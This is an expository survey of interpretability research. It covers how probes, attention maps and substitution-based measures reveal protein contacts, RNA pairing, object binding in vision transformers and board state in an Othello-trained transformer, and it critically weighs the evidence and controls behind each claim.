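Each attention head in a transformer gives every position a set of weights, which determine how much information it takes from each other position. For a protein with L residues, a head therefore produces an L by L table, called an attention map. Rao, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, showed that contacts can be read from these maps. Their probe, now known as the contact head, is a logistic regression, meaning a linear probe with two labels. Its score for a pair of residues is

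s = β₀ + Σₖ βₖ aₖ(i, j)

Here aₖ(i, j) is the attention between residues i and j in head k, averaged over both directions and corrected for background. During training, a penalty on the size of the β values pushes many of them to zero.

The version of ESM-2 with 650 million weights has 660 heads, so a probe of this kind has 661 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the structural probe for BERT. The recipe also needs few labelled proteins. *LM-GVP* applied it to another protein model using 20 randomly chosen proteins. Even 20 proteins provide many training examples, because a protein with 200 residues has nearly 20,000 pairs of residues.

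A probe this small could hardly learn folding by itself, and a control experiment in *SPOT-Contact-LM* supports this. When a deep network was trained with contact labels on sequences alone, only 6% of its most confident long-range predictions were correct. Its accuracy rose sharply when it received attention maps from ESM-1b, the predecessor of ESM-2.

Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, reduced the role of labels further. He ranked the heads of ESM-2 by their accuracy on ten labelled proteins and averaged the attention maps of the best ten, without fitting any weights. Specifying which ten of the 660 heads to use takes about 72 bits, whereas listing the contacts of ubiquitin, a small protein with 76 residues, takes roughly 600. The labels therefore contribute far too little information to account for the contacts the method finds in new proteins. The labels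 still matter, because averaging all 660 heads is much less accurate.

### The categorical Jacobian

In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) developed the categorical Jacobian, a method that uses no contact labels. It resembles perturbed masking but substitutes residues instead of hiding them.

Take a protein with 100 residues. The researcher runs ESM-2 on the original sequence and records its output, which is a score for each of the 20 amino acids at each of the 100 positions. The researcher then puts every amino acid at every position in turn and runs the network again each time. This makes 2,000 substituted sequences, 100 of which are identical to the original. Each entry of the Jacobian is a difference between two scores:

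J(i, a, j, b) = (score of b at position j with a placed at i) − (score of b at j in the original)

Every run yields 2,000 differences, so the Jacobian has 4,000,000 entries. The conversion step reduces them to a 100 by 100 map. It first centres the entries by subtracting averages, which removes effects that are the same for all amino acids. It then makes the result symmetrical by averaging the influence of position i on position j with that of j on i. Finally, it takes the 20 by 20 block of numbers for each pair of positions and computes the square root of the sum of their squares, which is the pair's score, c(i, j).

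Some residues affect everything and would appear to touch everything. The last step therefore subtracts a background:

corrected score = c(i, j) − (total for i × total for j) / (total for the whole map)

If the scores involving i add up to 60, those involving j to 40 and the whole map to 1,200, the background is 60 × 40 / 1,200 = 2, and a raw score of 5 becomes 3.

This procedure recovers the couplings when applied to a Potts model. The model's score for b at position j is a constant plus the sum of the couplings Wᵢⱼ(xᵢ, b) with the residues xᵢ at all other positions. Placing a at position i changes the score by Wᵢⱼ(a, b) − Wᵢⱼ(xᵢ, b). The second term is the same for every a, so centring removes it. Researchers can therefore compare ESM-2 with the classical method coupling by coupling. Zhang and colleagues found that the two sets of couplings became more alike as ESM-2 grew, up to about 150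 million weights.

The name "Jacobian" is slightly misleading. When Zhang and colleagues used very small changes to the input, as the definition of a derivative requires, the contacts were less accurate. Accuracy improved with larger changes and was best when they replaced the amino acid entirely. A derivative describes a network only near the original input, and replacing an amino acid is a larger change than that.

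This conversion step is also less likely to create structure than the tree-building algorithms used on BERT. It only ranks pairs, so if the scores were random, the top pairs would be contacts about as often as any others. In ubiquitin, about 5% of the pairs at least 12 positions apart are contacts.

### Two readings and a measured answer

The usual test considers pairs of residues that are about 24 or more positions apart. It takes the highest-scoring pairs, half as many as the protein has residues, and counts how many touch in the measured structure. Zhang and colleagues applied this test to 1,431 proteins, using the version of ESM-2 with 3 billion weights. About 80% of the pairs picked by the categorical Jacobian touched, compared with about 87% for the contact head and 67% for a classical model fitted to an alignment of each protein's relatives.

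The trained probe and the influence measure thus score much closer to each other than they did for grammar in BERT. The contact head's lead of 7 points does not necessarily mean that it learned folding from its labels, because Thorstenson's average of ten heads, which has no fitted weights, also beats the Jacobian. The table gives his results for the 650-million-parameter version, as the percentage of top pairs that touch.

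| Method | Labelled proteins | 200 proteins from Zhang's set | 29 newer proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all heads | 0 | – | 16.3 |
| Logistic regression on all heads | 50 | – | 45.7 |
| Average of the ten best heads | 10 | 76.2 | 45.9 |
| Categorical Jacobian | 0 | 73.3 | 36.9 |

The newer proteins became public after ESM-2's training data was collected, and Thorstenson kept only those without a close relative in a large sequence database. The ten-head average scored about 30 points lower on them, and the Jacobian about 36 points lower. He treats these drops as an upper limit on the effect of overlap with the training data, since the newer proteins may also be harder. Even so, the 80% that Zhang and colleagues reported probably overstates how well ESM-2 would do on an unfamiliar protein. Their selection favoured well-studied families, each with more than 1,000 aligned sequences.

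A measured structure shows whether a predicted contact is real, but not whether the network uses it. The Jacobian provides some evidence of use because it shows that changing one residue alters ESM-2's prediction for the residue it touches. Attention maps alone don't show this. The Jacobian also works on networks without attention, such as the one in *Long-context Protein Language Modeling Using Bidirectional Mamba with Shared Projection Layers* (2024).

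Contacts cannot always be read accurately from a model trained on proteins. ProGen2 predicts each residue only from those before it. In its larger version, only 19% of the best attention head's top pairs were contacts. Using the effects of substitutions on the model's internal vectors instead, less than 6% of the top pairs were contacts. Thorstenson suspects that the training objective is the reason, but points out that ProGen2 differs from the other models in several ways.

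### Stored statistics or the physics of folding

ESM-2 might find contacts because it has learned how physical forces fold a protein chain. It might instead have stored a coevolution model for each whole protein family, or statistics about pairs of short sequence stretches that occur in many families. Zhang and colleagues argue that it stored statistics about these pairs, which they call interacting motifs.

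Earlier work had given evidence against the idea that ESM-2 predicts structures from physics. It predicts them better for proteins with many relatives in its training data, but the laws of physics do not depend on how many relatives a protein has. Zhang and colleagues added a test with isoforms, variants of a protein made from the same gene. They collected 18 that lack part of the folded structure. One isoform of human myoglobin lacks two of the helices that normally cover its water-repelling interior. ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, predicted almost exactly the usual shape for the remaining part, with an average deviation of 0.81 ångströms. This shape is physically improbable because it leaves water-repelling residues exposed.

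Nobody has measured the structures of these variants, so the error is likely but unproven. It occurs in both ESMFold, which was trained on known structures, and AlphaFold2, which uses alignments. It might therefore come from the structural training rather than the language model.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the language model more directly. They masked all of a protein except two touching stretches of 11 residues and checked whether the contact head still found the contact. Next, they revealed more residues, either next to the stretches or at random positions. Neighbouring residues were about 2.5 to 3 times as effective as random ones, whereas location should matter little if ESM-2 had to recognise the whole protein. For stretches 50 to 100 positions apart, the head recovered half the contacts once 22 residues were visible on the outer side of each stretch.

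The contacts often returned suddenly. In a starch-binding protein, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices when given 13 extra residues on each side, and the full contact when given 14. Such jumps occurred in 64% to 82% of the pairs of stretches whose contacts returned, depending on the distance between the two stretches. A gradual calculation of forces would be unlikely to produce such jumps, but a system that recognises familiar motifs might.

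It is less certain whether ESM-2 recognises motifs or whole families. The researchers acknowledge that a long continuous stretch may be enough to identify the family. In some cases ESM-2 also predicted contacts in parts of the protein that were still masked, which suggests that it had recognised something larger than the visible pieces. These experiments hid most of the sequence, so they may not show how ESM-2 treats a complete protein.

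Zhang and colleagues also estimated that separate coupling tables for 20,000 protein families, with an average length of 256 residues, would take about 261 billion numbers. If each residue has only four important partners, the total falls to about 4 billion, close to the number of weights beyond which ESM-2 improves little. The comparison makes it plausible that ESM-2 stores these statistics, but it assumes that one weight stores one coupling.

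Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested the link with coevolution by replacing every amino acid with another throughout a family, for example every K with W and every W with D. Columns that varied together still do so after the swap, and they prove that two standard classical methods return the same contacts. For nine proteins, however, ESM-2's Jacobian kept only 1.5% of its original top contacts, and the contact head kept 2.8%.

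They conclude that accurate contacts don't prove that a model computes them from coevolution. This is right if "computes" means deriving contacts from an alignment, as a Potts model does, but it is a weaker objection to Zhang's claim that ESM-2 stored the statistics during training. Relabelling the amino acids preserves the statistics of a whole alignment, which is what the classical method received. ESM-2 received a single relabelled sequence, and statistics stored for the original letters would not help it there, just as knowing English doesn't let someone read one sentence in an unfamiliar cipher. A physical model should change its answer too, because the new letters describe a different molecule, so the collapse doesn't show whether ESM-2 uses physics or stored statistics.

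Batra and Keluskar partly address the unequal treatment by testing MSA Transformer, a model that reads whole alignments. It kept only 14.7% of its contacts, even though it was given the relabelled alignment. But it too had been trained only on the ordinary alphabet.

The milder relabelling, which swapped residues only within groups of chemically similar ones, is more informative. ESM-2 kept 65.5% of its contacts. In cytochrome c, the swaps changed 76 of 104 positions and about 70% of the contacts survived, whereas random substitutions at the same positions left about 1%. ESM-2 therefore can't be relying on exact copies of training sequences, since it also recognises altered versions that occur nowhere in nature. This tolerance is uneven, however, and in a part of protein G only 7% of the contacts survived the milder relabelling.

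### Dependency maps for DNA and RNA

DNA and RNA are chains of nucleotides, which come in four kinds. An RNA chain also folds, mostly because certain nucleotides pair up. Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, applied almost the same measure to models that predict missing nucleotides. They replaced each nucleotide with the three alternatives and recorded how the odds of every nucleotide changed at every other position:

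d(i, j) = largest value of | log (odds of b at j with a placed at i / original odds of b at j) |

Each entry in a dependency map is the largest value over all choices of a and b. In 172 yeast transfer RNAs, which help to build proteins, these maps identified the paired nucleotides almost perfectly. Substitution worked better than derivatives or masking. Masking may therefore also have understated the dependencies between words in BERT, although words and nucleotides are very different.

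Training on labels can narrow a predictor to fewer kinds of contact than the language model has learned, as happened with RiNALMo, a language model for RNA. Its developers also trained it on labelled structures to predict ordinary base pairs, and the trained predictor found those pairs more accurately than the dependency maps did. But RNA also has less regular contacts that hold its three-dimensional shape together. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking, the maps scored 0.8 for these contacts and the trained predictor 0.64. In one transfer RNA, the map showed six of the eight contacts that exist only in the three-dimensional fold, and the trained predictor missed them.

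Tomaz da Silva and colleagues also used the maps to make new predictions. They treated living *E. coli* with a chemical that reacts with unpaired nucleotides, and the results supported four RNA structures that nobody had described. Agreement with a later measurement is stronger evidence than agreement with known structures, because nobody could have adjusted the method to fit it.

In DNA, the maps revealed short blocks of nucleotides that all depend on each other. In yeast, these blocks located the binding sites of proteins that control genes about as well as patterns derived from binding experiments, although the model never received binding data. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* (2026) reports similar dependencies in a newer genome model. However, some patterns come from a model's design. Nucleotide Transformer predicts nucleotides in groups of six, so its maps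 contain artificial six-by-six blocks.

Models appear to learn RNA structure from variation between species. Models trained only on human DNA learned almost nothing about the structure of human transfer RNAs, even when the data included 3,202 people's genomes. Models trained on many species did learn it, including some trained without any human DNA. It would be surprising if a model had worked out the chemistry of base pairing from the sequences of one species.

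### REDIAL and memorised structures

In *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL*, Teng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found the categorical Jacobian too noisy for the RNA models they studied. They attribute the noise to RNA's small alphabet. A pair of positions has a block of 400 numbers in a protein but only 16 in RNA, so random fluctuations average out less.

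Their method, REDIAL, makes the same substitutions but records the change in the activations instead of the output scores. One of their models, StructRFM, has 640 activations at each position, which gives 4 × 640 = 2,560 numbers for each pair. REDIAL first rescales each activation to the same average and spread, because a few very large ones would otherwise outweigh the rest. The later steps are nearly the same as before. REDIAL takes a norm for each pair, corrects for background and averages over both directions.

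Thorstenson tried a similar replacement on ESM-2, and it made almost no difference (73.2% compared with 73.3%). This fits the idea that the advantage depends on a small alphabet. But Tomaz da Silva and colleagues obtained good RNA contacts from output probabilities, also with a four-letter alphabet. They used other models and kept the largest change instead of combining all of them, so alphabet size may be only part of the explanation. REDIAL also provides less evidence of use, because it doesn't measure effects on the output.

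On 533 RNAs with measured structures, REDIAL almost always found contacts more accurately in StructRFM than in another model, RNA-FM. When StructRFM's developers masked a nucleotide during training, they also masked its predicted base-pairing partner, so the model did not learn base pairing from sequences alone. Teng and colleagues note that they can't tell how much of the signal comes from coevolution and how much from the predicted pairs.

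They then examined RhoFold+, which predicts three-dimensional structures from RNA-FM's activations and, optionally, an alignment. One test case was TAR, a piece of HIV RNA with many published structures. The alignment search found only 19 sequences, all fragments of TAR, and REDIAL detected no couplings in RNA-FM. RhoFold+ still predicted the correct structure, with or without the alignment.

The other case was a stretch of messenger RNA rich in the nucleotides A and U, with no published structure and no related sequences in the database. REDIAL again found nothing. RhoFold+ predicted an unfolded chain, although A and U pair readily and earlier laboratory experiments indicate that this RNA folds. Teng and colleagues conclude that RhoFold+ had memorised TAR from its training structures and not learned the rules of base pairing.

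They chose both RNAs deliberately and don't claim that RhoFold+ always works this way. REDIAL's failure to find couplings also doesn't prove that RNA-FM contains none. But the prediction for TAR matched the measured structure although the language model apparently contributed nothing. Agreement with a laboratory measurement therefore cannot show which part of a system supplied the right answer.

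## Which image patches belong to the same object

Researchers ask a question about vision models much like the one about protein contacts. They test whether a network's activations reveal that two small square patches of a photograph show the same object. Annotators have outlined the objects in many photographs, so researchers can compare the test's results with those outlines. The outlines depend more on human judgement than a measured protein structure does, because an annotator has to decide, for example, whether a mug's handle is a separate object.

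### Patches and the binding problem

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and treats them much as a language model treats words. It turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, adds information about the patch's position, and passes the vectors through its layers. DINOv2, for example, divides an image of 518 by 518 pixels into 1,369 patches. A large object can cover hundreds of patches, and the input doesn't indicate which ones belong to the same object.

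Psychologists and neuroscientists call the brain's version of this problem the binding problem. Different brain areas process colour, shape and motion, so the brain needs some way to combine the features that belong to one object. People with Balint's syndrome can perceive features but have trouble binding them. Some cognitive scientists doubted that vision transformers could bind features, because these networks lack the feedback loops that may let a brain refine its grouping over time. Other researchers built networks with explicit "slots" that compete for parts of the image.

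In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) wrote that "object binding naturally emerges in large, pretrained vision transformers", especially in DINOv2. By binding they mean that the network represents whether two patches belong to the same object, a property they call *IsSameObject*. They called binding "an acquired rather than innate ability" and claimed that this information guides attention and serves the training objective.

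### Probes for pairs of patches

Li and colleagues trained probes on ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. Each probe receives the activations x and y of two patches from the same layer and returns the probability p that they belong to the same object. The main designs were:

- linear: p = σ(w·x + w·y + b)
- diagonal quadratic: p = σ(w₁x₁y₁ + w₂x₂y₂ + … + b)
- quadratic: p = σ(xᵀWy + b)
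- pointwise: p = softmax(Cx + c) · softmax(Cy + c)

Here σ is the logistic function. The diagonal probe multiplies each entry of x by the same entry of y, while the full quadratic probe can combine any entry of x with any entry of y. The pointwise probe first assigns each patch to a class, such as "car", or to a numbered object, and then compares the two patches' assignments.

The full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards. Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores *IsSameObject* in quadratic form, which would suit attention, since attention heads also multiply the activations of two patches.

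The quadratic probe's advantage over the linear probe is weak evidence for this, because a linear probe can't detect sameness even in the simplest case. Suppose the activation is 1 for every patch of a car and −1 for every patch of a boat. The activations of two patches add up to 2 or −2 if they belong to the same object and 0 if they don't, so no single threshold on the sum separates the two cases. A quadratic probe can use the product, which is 1 for the same object and −1 for different objects, so it would do better even if each patch only carried a label for its object.

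The comparison with the pointwise probes is more informative. If the network distinguished only between classes, comparing classes should work about as well as comparing the patches directly. Comparing classes worked less well, so the activations seem to contain something more specific than class. But part of the gap may come from training, because the quadratic probe learned from pairs of patches, whereas the pointwise probes learned to label patches one at a time.

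### Correcting for the commonest answer

Most pairs of patches in the photographs belong to different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time. A fairer score is the share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves:

share = (accuracy − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

The baseline accuracy is 72.6%, which leaves 27.4 points of possible improvement. The probe on DINOv2-Large reached 90.2%, a gain of 17.6 points, or 64% of the possible improvement. The probe on MAE reached 76.3%, a gain of 3.7 points, or 14%. DINOv2-Large's gain is therefore almost five times MAE's, although its raw accuracy is less than 1.2 times as high.

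The table gives the accuracies Li and colleagues report in the conference proceedings, with the corrected scores added. Depth is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

| Network | Training task | Accuracy | Share of possible improvement | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | Match different views of an image | 86.7% | 51% | 1.00 |
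| DINOv2-Base | The same | 87.5% | 54% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | The same | 90.2% | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | The same | 88.8% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Supervised | Name the main object in an image | 84.2% | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9% | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE | Reconstruct hidden patches | 76.3% | 14% | 0.13 |

Always answering "different" is also an easy baseline to beat. Li and colleagues scored 77.16% by applying a single threshold to the distance between two patches' vectors. That is higher than MAE's trained probe scored, though the two figures may come from different networks. DINOv2-Large achieves 57% of the possible improvement from the threshold's score to 100%.

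They also tested two simpler predictors, the similarity of the two vectors and the next layer's attention weights, training only a constant for each. The quadratic probe beat both. As printed, the formulas for these comparisons make "same object" less likely the more alike two patches are. This is presumably a misprint, but if they ran the comparisons that way, the results would be weak evidence.

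### How far the word "naturally" is justified

Li and colleagues did not give any of the networks object outlines during training. The supervised network learned from only one human label per image, and CLIP learned from captions. The training objectives therefore did not include whether patches belong to the same object, and in that sense the claim is well supported.

The probe's labels came from object outlines drawn by people, and Li and colleagues call their method of extracting the binding information "supervised". The annotators' idea of an object therefore determined what the probe was trained to find, though, as with any probe, this doesn't count against the claim about the network's training. The full quadratic probe also has more than half a million adjustable numbers for DINOv2-Large, and they report no control task to measure how much it can memorise.

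The weak result for MAE is Li and colleagues' best evidence that the architecture alone does not produce binding. MAE is also a vision transformer that receives patches and their positions, so the architecture and these inputs can't be enough for 90% accuracy. But Li and colleagues did not test a network with random weights, and MAE is an imperfect substitute because training can remove information as well as add it. A random network might score higher or lower than MAE.

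They also report no probe given only the colours of the two patches, or only their positions. Such a probe could do fairly well, because neighbouring patches of similar colour often belong to the same object. MAE's result gives a rough idea of how well, since its best layer is close to the input, where the activations still consist largely of colour, texture and position.

The proceedings and another version of the paper differ on which network was weak. The other version's main table gives 82.9% for MAE and 76.3% for the supervised network, and its abstract lists MAE among the models in which binding emerges reliably. But its appendix describes MAE as close to the baseline, which fits the proceedings. A later study by another researcher also found almost no binding information in MAE, so the proceedings are probably right.

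The explanations changed along with the results. In one version, the explanation is that separating objects does little to help a network name the main object in an image but does help it reconstruct hidden patches. The proceedings version drops the point about reconstruction and says instead that learning to name objects provides useful information about them. Both explanations sound reasonable, so neither is much evidence about why a training objective produces binding. The networks were also trained on different collections of images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

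### Four red vehicles

Li and colleagues also tested DINOv2-Large on an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers, it separated the individual vehicles, and in the late layers, it increasingly treated all the cars as one object. Li and colleagues say that binding emerges in the middle of the network and then gradually disappears.

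On ordinary photographs, however, the probe was most accurate about three quarters of the way through the network. The two results are compatible if few photographs contain several objects of the same class, because grouping by class then usually gives the right answer. A probe can therefore be accurate on photographs even if it fails to tell similar objects apart.

A network can't separate identical cars without information about position. If two patches have the same pixels and the network receives no positions, attention and every later layer produce the same result for both. Li and colleagues found that probes for a patch's coordinates became noticeably less accurate at layer 21 of 24, and suggest that the network discards position once it is no longer needed.

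They then compared four identical cars by subtracting the activations of the first car's patches from those of the matching patches on the others. The differences formed three clusters, one for each of the other cars, which they interpret as representations of individual objects. But every patch of the second car is offset from its counterpart on the first by the same distance and direction in the image, so a network that recorded only position might produce similar clusters.

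### Shuffling the binding information

To test whether the network uses the information, Li and colleagues multiplied each patch's activation by the probe's matrix W and called the result the patch's binding vector. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they shuffled these vectors among the patches of an image. In a second experiment, they moved each patch's binding vector towards the average for its object, which they computed from the human outlines.

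They measured how well a newly trained linear classifier could then divide the image into classes, such as "car" and "road", and into individual objects. The scores measure how closely the classifier's regions overlap with the correct ones, where 100 is perfect. They also computed a simplified version of DINOv2's training loss, which is lower when the network does better.

| Change to the binding vectors | Classes | Individual objects | Training loss |
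|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.91 | 36.37 | – |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.59 | 37.02 | – |

Shuffling everything lowered the score for individual objects by a fifth and raised the training loss by 9%. The score for individual objects fell more than the score for classes, as one would expect if the vectors carry binding information.

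The segmentation scores are only indirect evidence that the network uses this information, because they come from a classifier that is a new probe, retrained after each change. The training loss is closer to the network's own task. But Li and colleagues don't report what happens when an equally large, randomly chosen part of the activations is shuffled, so any disturbance of that size might raise the loss. The objection to removal experiments on BERT also applies, since the probe's matrix may pick up class, colour or position along with binding. Replacing the vectors with averages from the correct outlines improved the object score by only 1.9 points.

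The abstract states that ablating *IsSameObject* "degrades downstream performance". In their limitations, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal relationship between object binding and performance on downstream tasks. These statements are compatible because shuffling part of the activations can reduce performance for reasons other than the loss of binding.

The paper's claim that binding guides attention rests on a correlation. On a simplified image with two identical cars, the researchers compared the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next and found correlations of 0.163 and 0.201 in two middle layers. Binding scores therefore account for about 3% to 4% of the variation in attention. Patches that look alike could receive both high attention and high binding scores, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

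### Continuity, distance and class

Later studies examined which cues the probe relies on. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested continuity, the tendency to see pieces of a smooth outline as parts of one thing. They generated images with two identical blobs and trained quadratic probes to tell whether two patches came from the same blob. They then tested the probes after rotating each patch or shuffling the patches within a blob, which breaks the outline but keeps the pixels and the overall area.

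Across vision transformers with different training tasks, the probes were generally more accurate on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, so a continuous outline seems to help. But their accuracy on scrambled images was still far above the 50.1% baseline, so much of their success doesn't depend on one. The probes' training data also contained no scrambled images, which may explain part of the drop, as with the probes that researchers tested on nonsense sentences.

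Tartaglini and Lepori also looked for attention heads that respond to continuity. They slid one patch of a blob's edge into and out of alignment and recorded how much attention it received from neighbouring patches. They divided this by the attention it received after being rotated to get an index, where 8 means the patch received eight times as much attention when the outline was continuous. Most heads with high indices were in the first four layers, and they were largely the same heads for blobs, open curves and natural objects.

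Replacing the output of the five most sensitive heads with its average often reduced the binding probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. Removing random heads usually had a less selective effect. This is evidence that the five heads help produce the information the probe reads, but it doesn't show that the network's final output depends on that information.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answer changes with the distance between two patches of the same object. In DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the average probability of "same object" on the largest objects fell from 0.74 for patches less than three steps apart on the grid to 0.50 for patches at least 22 steps apart. The fall was similar for objects of different sizes. Singal describes it with the formula

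P(d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level it approaches at long range. On a second collection of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. Accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5% for objects of two to four patches, but 61.6% for objects of 64 or more.

Singal notes that some fall with distance is expected, because nearby patches tend to look alike, and puts more weight on the level c. This level is hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe gives the same answer for equally distant patches of different objects.

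The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to correctly classify two patches as belonging to different objects when the objects shared a class. Matching the pairs for distance or object size barely changed this gap. A simple similarity threshold had a gap of only 5 to 6 points, and Singal concludes from this that the probe uses something beyond similarity. That seems right, but the gap measures errors, so the probe is using class and not the identity of an individual object.

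Singal attributes the fall with distance to the activations rather than the probe, because it appeared with three different kinds of probe. But all three were trained on the same kind of labels. In photographs, patches that are close together or share a class often belong to the same object, so training can lead any probe to rely on distance and class. Training probes on pairs in which neither distance nor class predicts whether the patches belong to the same object would test this explanation better.

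The probe on CLIP ranked a same-object pair above a different-object pair 85% of the time, and the probe on MAE did so 54% of the time. Guessing gives 50%. Singal tested only one layer of each network and made no interventions.

### Which colour goes with which shape

Binding requires a network to represent both which patches form an object and which features belong together, for example that the square is red and the circle is blue. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the original study, defines binding as information about which combinations of features are present. It measures this as the mutual information between the activations and the list of objects in the image. A probe's loss again gives only a lower limit on this quantity.

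The objects in the images came in eight colours and eight shapes, which allow 64 kinds. Each image contained 18 kinds, made from six colours and six shapes. Knowing an image's colours and shapes therefore narrows the possible kinds to 36 but doesn't determine which 18 are present. The uncertainty about the objects was 39.9 bits.

Vision transformers usually have one extra vector that summarises the whole image. The best probe recovered 19.4 bits, or 48.5% of the binding information, from this vector in DINOv2-Large. A probe that used the vectors of all the patches recovered 36.8 bits, or 92.2%.

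Huang and colleagues correct a probe's accuracy in the same way as above and call the result "error reduction". A linear probe on the summary vector achieved an error reduction of 37.4%. Because always answering "absent" is right for 71.9% of the possible objects, this corresponds to a raw accuracy of about 82%. But the probe recovered only 0.8% of the binding information that remained after they subtracted what follows from knowing the colours and shapes.

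Huang and colleagues conclude that the summary vector encodes less than half of the binding information, but a more powerful probe might find more. They acknowledge that they measured what a probe can decode, not what the network uses. The high figure for the patches is less surprising than it looks, because the objects didn't overlap. The colour and shape of a red square were already together in one place, and the probe could learn to decode them from there.

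Behavioural tests reveal more failures. DINOv2 produces only vectors, so researchers usually run these tests on models that combine a vision transformer with a language model and can describe images. Huang and colleagues discuss a study by Campbell and others in which such a model described scenes less accurately as more of the objects shared features. In another study, a model given a grid of patterns described one cell as "a triangle with an X inside", combining parts of two neighbouring cells. Showing the cells as separate images greatly reduced such errors.

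These mistakes show that decodable binding information in a vision transformer, even 92% of it in simple images, doesn't guarantee that a system built on the transformer will answer correctly. The language model may fail to retrieve the information, so the mistakes don't prove that the vision transformer lacks it.

### Grouping patches without labels

Grouping patches directly by the similarity of their activations also avoids a probe that learns from outlines. Each attention head computes three vectors for a patch. The query determines what the patch attends to, the key determines what attends to it, and the value is the content it passes on. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, 2026) compares all pairs of patches by each kind of vector and averages the three resulting maps for every head.

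They then clustered the heads from all layers by the similarity of their maps. Earlier work had found the clearest object information in the final layer, so they chose the cluster with the most heads from that layer. In a network with 12 heads per layer, this cluster left out about four heads from the final layer and included many from layers 8 to 10. Using the selected heads in TokenCut, an existing method that separates an object from its background, raised the share of images with correctly located objects by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points.

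This method wasn't trained on labels, so its success can't come from a probe that learned what an object is. The conversion step still contributes to the result, because it always returns an object, just as the algorithms used on BERT always returned a tree. Separating a car from the road is also easier than separating it from an identical car next to it.

Two patches can have similar vectors without affecting each other. None of these studies tests whether changing one patch affects the network's representation of another more when both belong to the same object. Tartaglini and Lepori's continuity index comes closest, but it measures attention between neighbouring patches rather than their effect on each other's activations.

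A measure of this kind could follow the methods used on BERT and protein models. The researcher would replace patch j, for example with a patch from another photograph, and record how far the final vector of patch i moves:

f(i, j) = ‖hᵢ(original) − hᵢ(patch j replaced)‖

For DINOv2, replacing each patch once would take 1,369 runs per image and give a score for each patch's effect on every other patch. The researcher would subtract a background to correct for patches that affect everything, then compare pairs within one object with pairs from different objects, matching them for distance, colour and class. In a photograph of two deer, replacing a patch on one deer's head should then affect that deer's flank more than an equally distant flank of the other deer. Repeating the measurement with random weights would show how much of the difference comes from training.

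Even a clear difference would not show that the network uses the vectors that Li and colleagues' probe identifies. To test this, a researcher could swap the binding vectors of two identical cars and check whether attention and later activations change as if each car's patches belonged to the other car. Li and colleagues cite a similar experiment on language models, in which researchers edited the information linking a person to an attribute, which reassigned the attribute to someone else.

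## The board in a model trained on Othello moves

The rules of Othello determine whether each square is empty, black or white after every move, so researchers can check a probe's answers exactly. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves and tested whether its activations represent the board.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same player. The trapped discs then change colour, which can happen to the same disc many times in one game. If a row reads black, white, white, empty, black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black.

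The transformer has eight layers and 512 activations at each position. Its input is a list of moves, such as "D3, C5", and its vocabulary has one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place discs. The input doesn't include the players, the colours or the layout of the board, so nothing in it indicates that B4 and C4 are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained two models to predict the next move, one on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves and the other on about 112,000 games from human championships. Neither model received labels for the state of the board, so any representation of the board in the activations would have come from learning to predict moves.

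In games that the models had not seen, the synthetic model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, and the championship model's was illegal 5.17% of the time. For an untrained model, the figure was 93.29%. Li and colleagues also removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, from the synthetic training data. A model trained on the remaining games made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it can't have been repeating memorised games. These tests show that the models' predictions largely follow the rules, but not whether the models do this by tracking the board.

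### Probes for the state of each square

The moves determine the board, so the question is how easily a probe can extract the board from the activations, as with grammar in BERT. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, and then nonlinear probes with one hidden layer, to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table gives the percentage of squares classified correctly at the best layer.

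| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Trained on championship games | 76.4 | 90.6 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 79.6 | 98.3 |

The nonlinear probe was nearly 24 points more accurate on the synthetic model than on the untrained one, while the linear probe was only about 6 points more accurate. If the nonlinear probe had worked out the board from a record of the moves, it should have had some success on the untrained model too, but there it barely beat the linear probe. The untrained model may scramble the moves in a way that makes them hard for the probe to use, so this doesn't rule out a contribution from the probe. It is still good evidence that training made the board much easier to extract, which is the sense of "naturally learned" that requires an untrained baseline.

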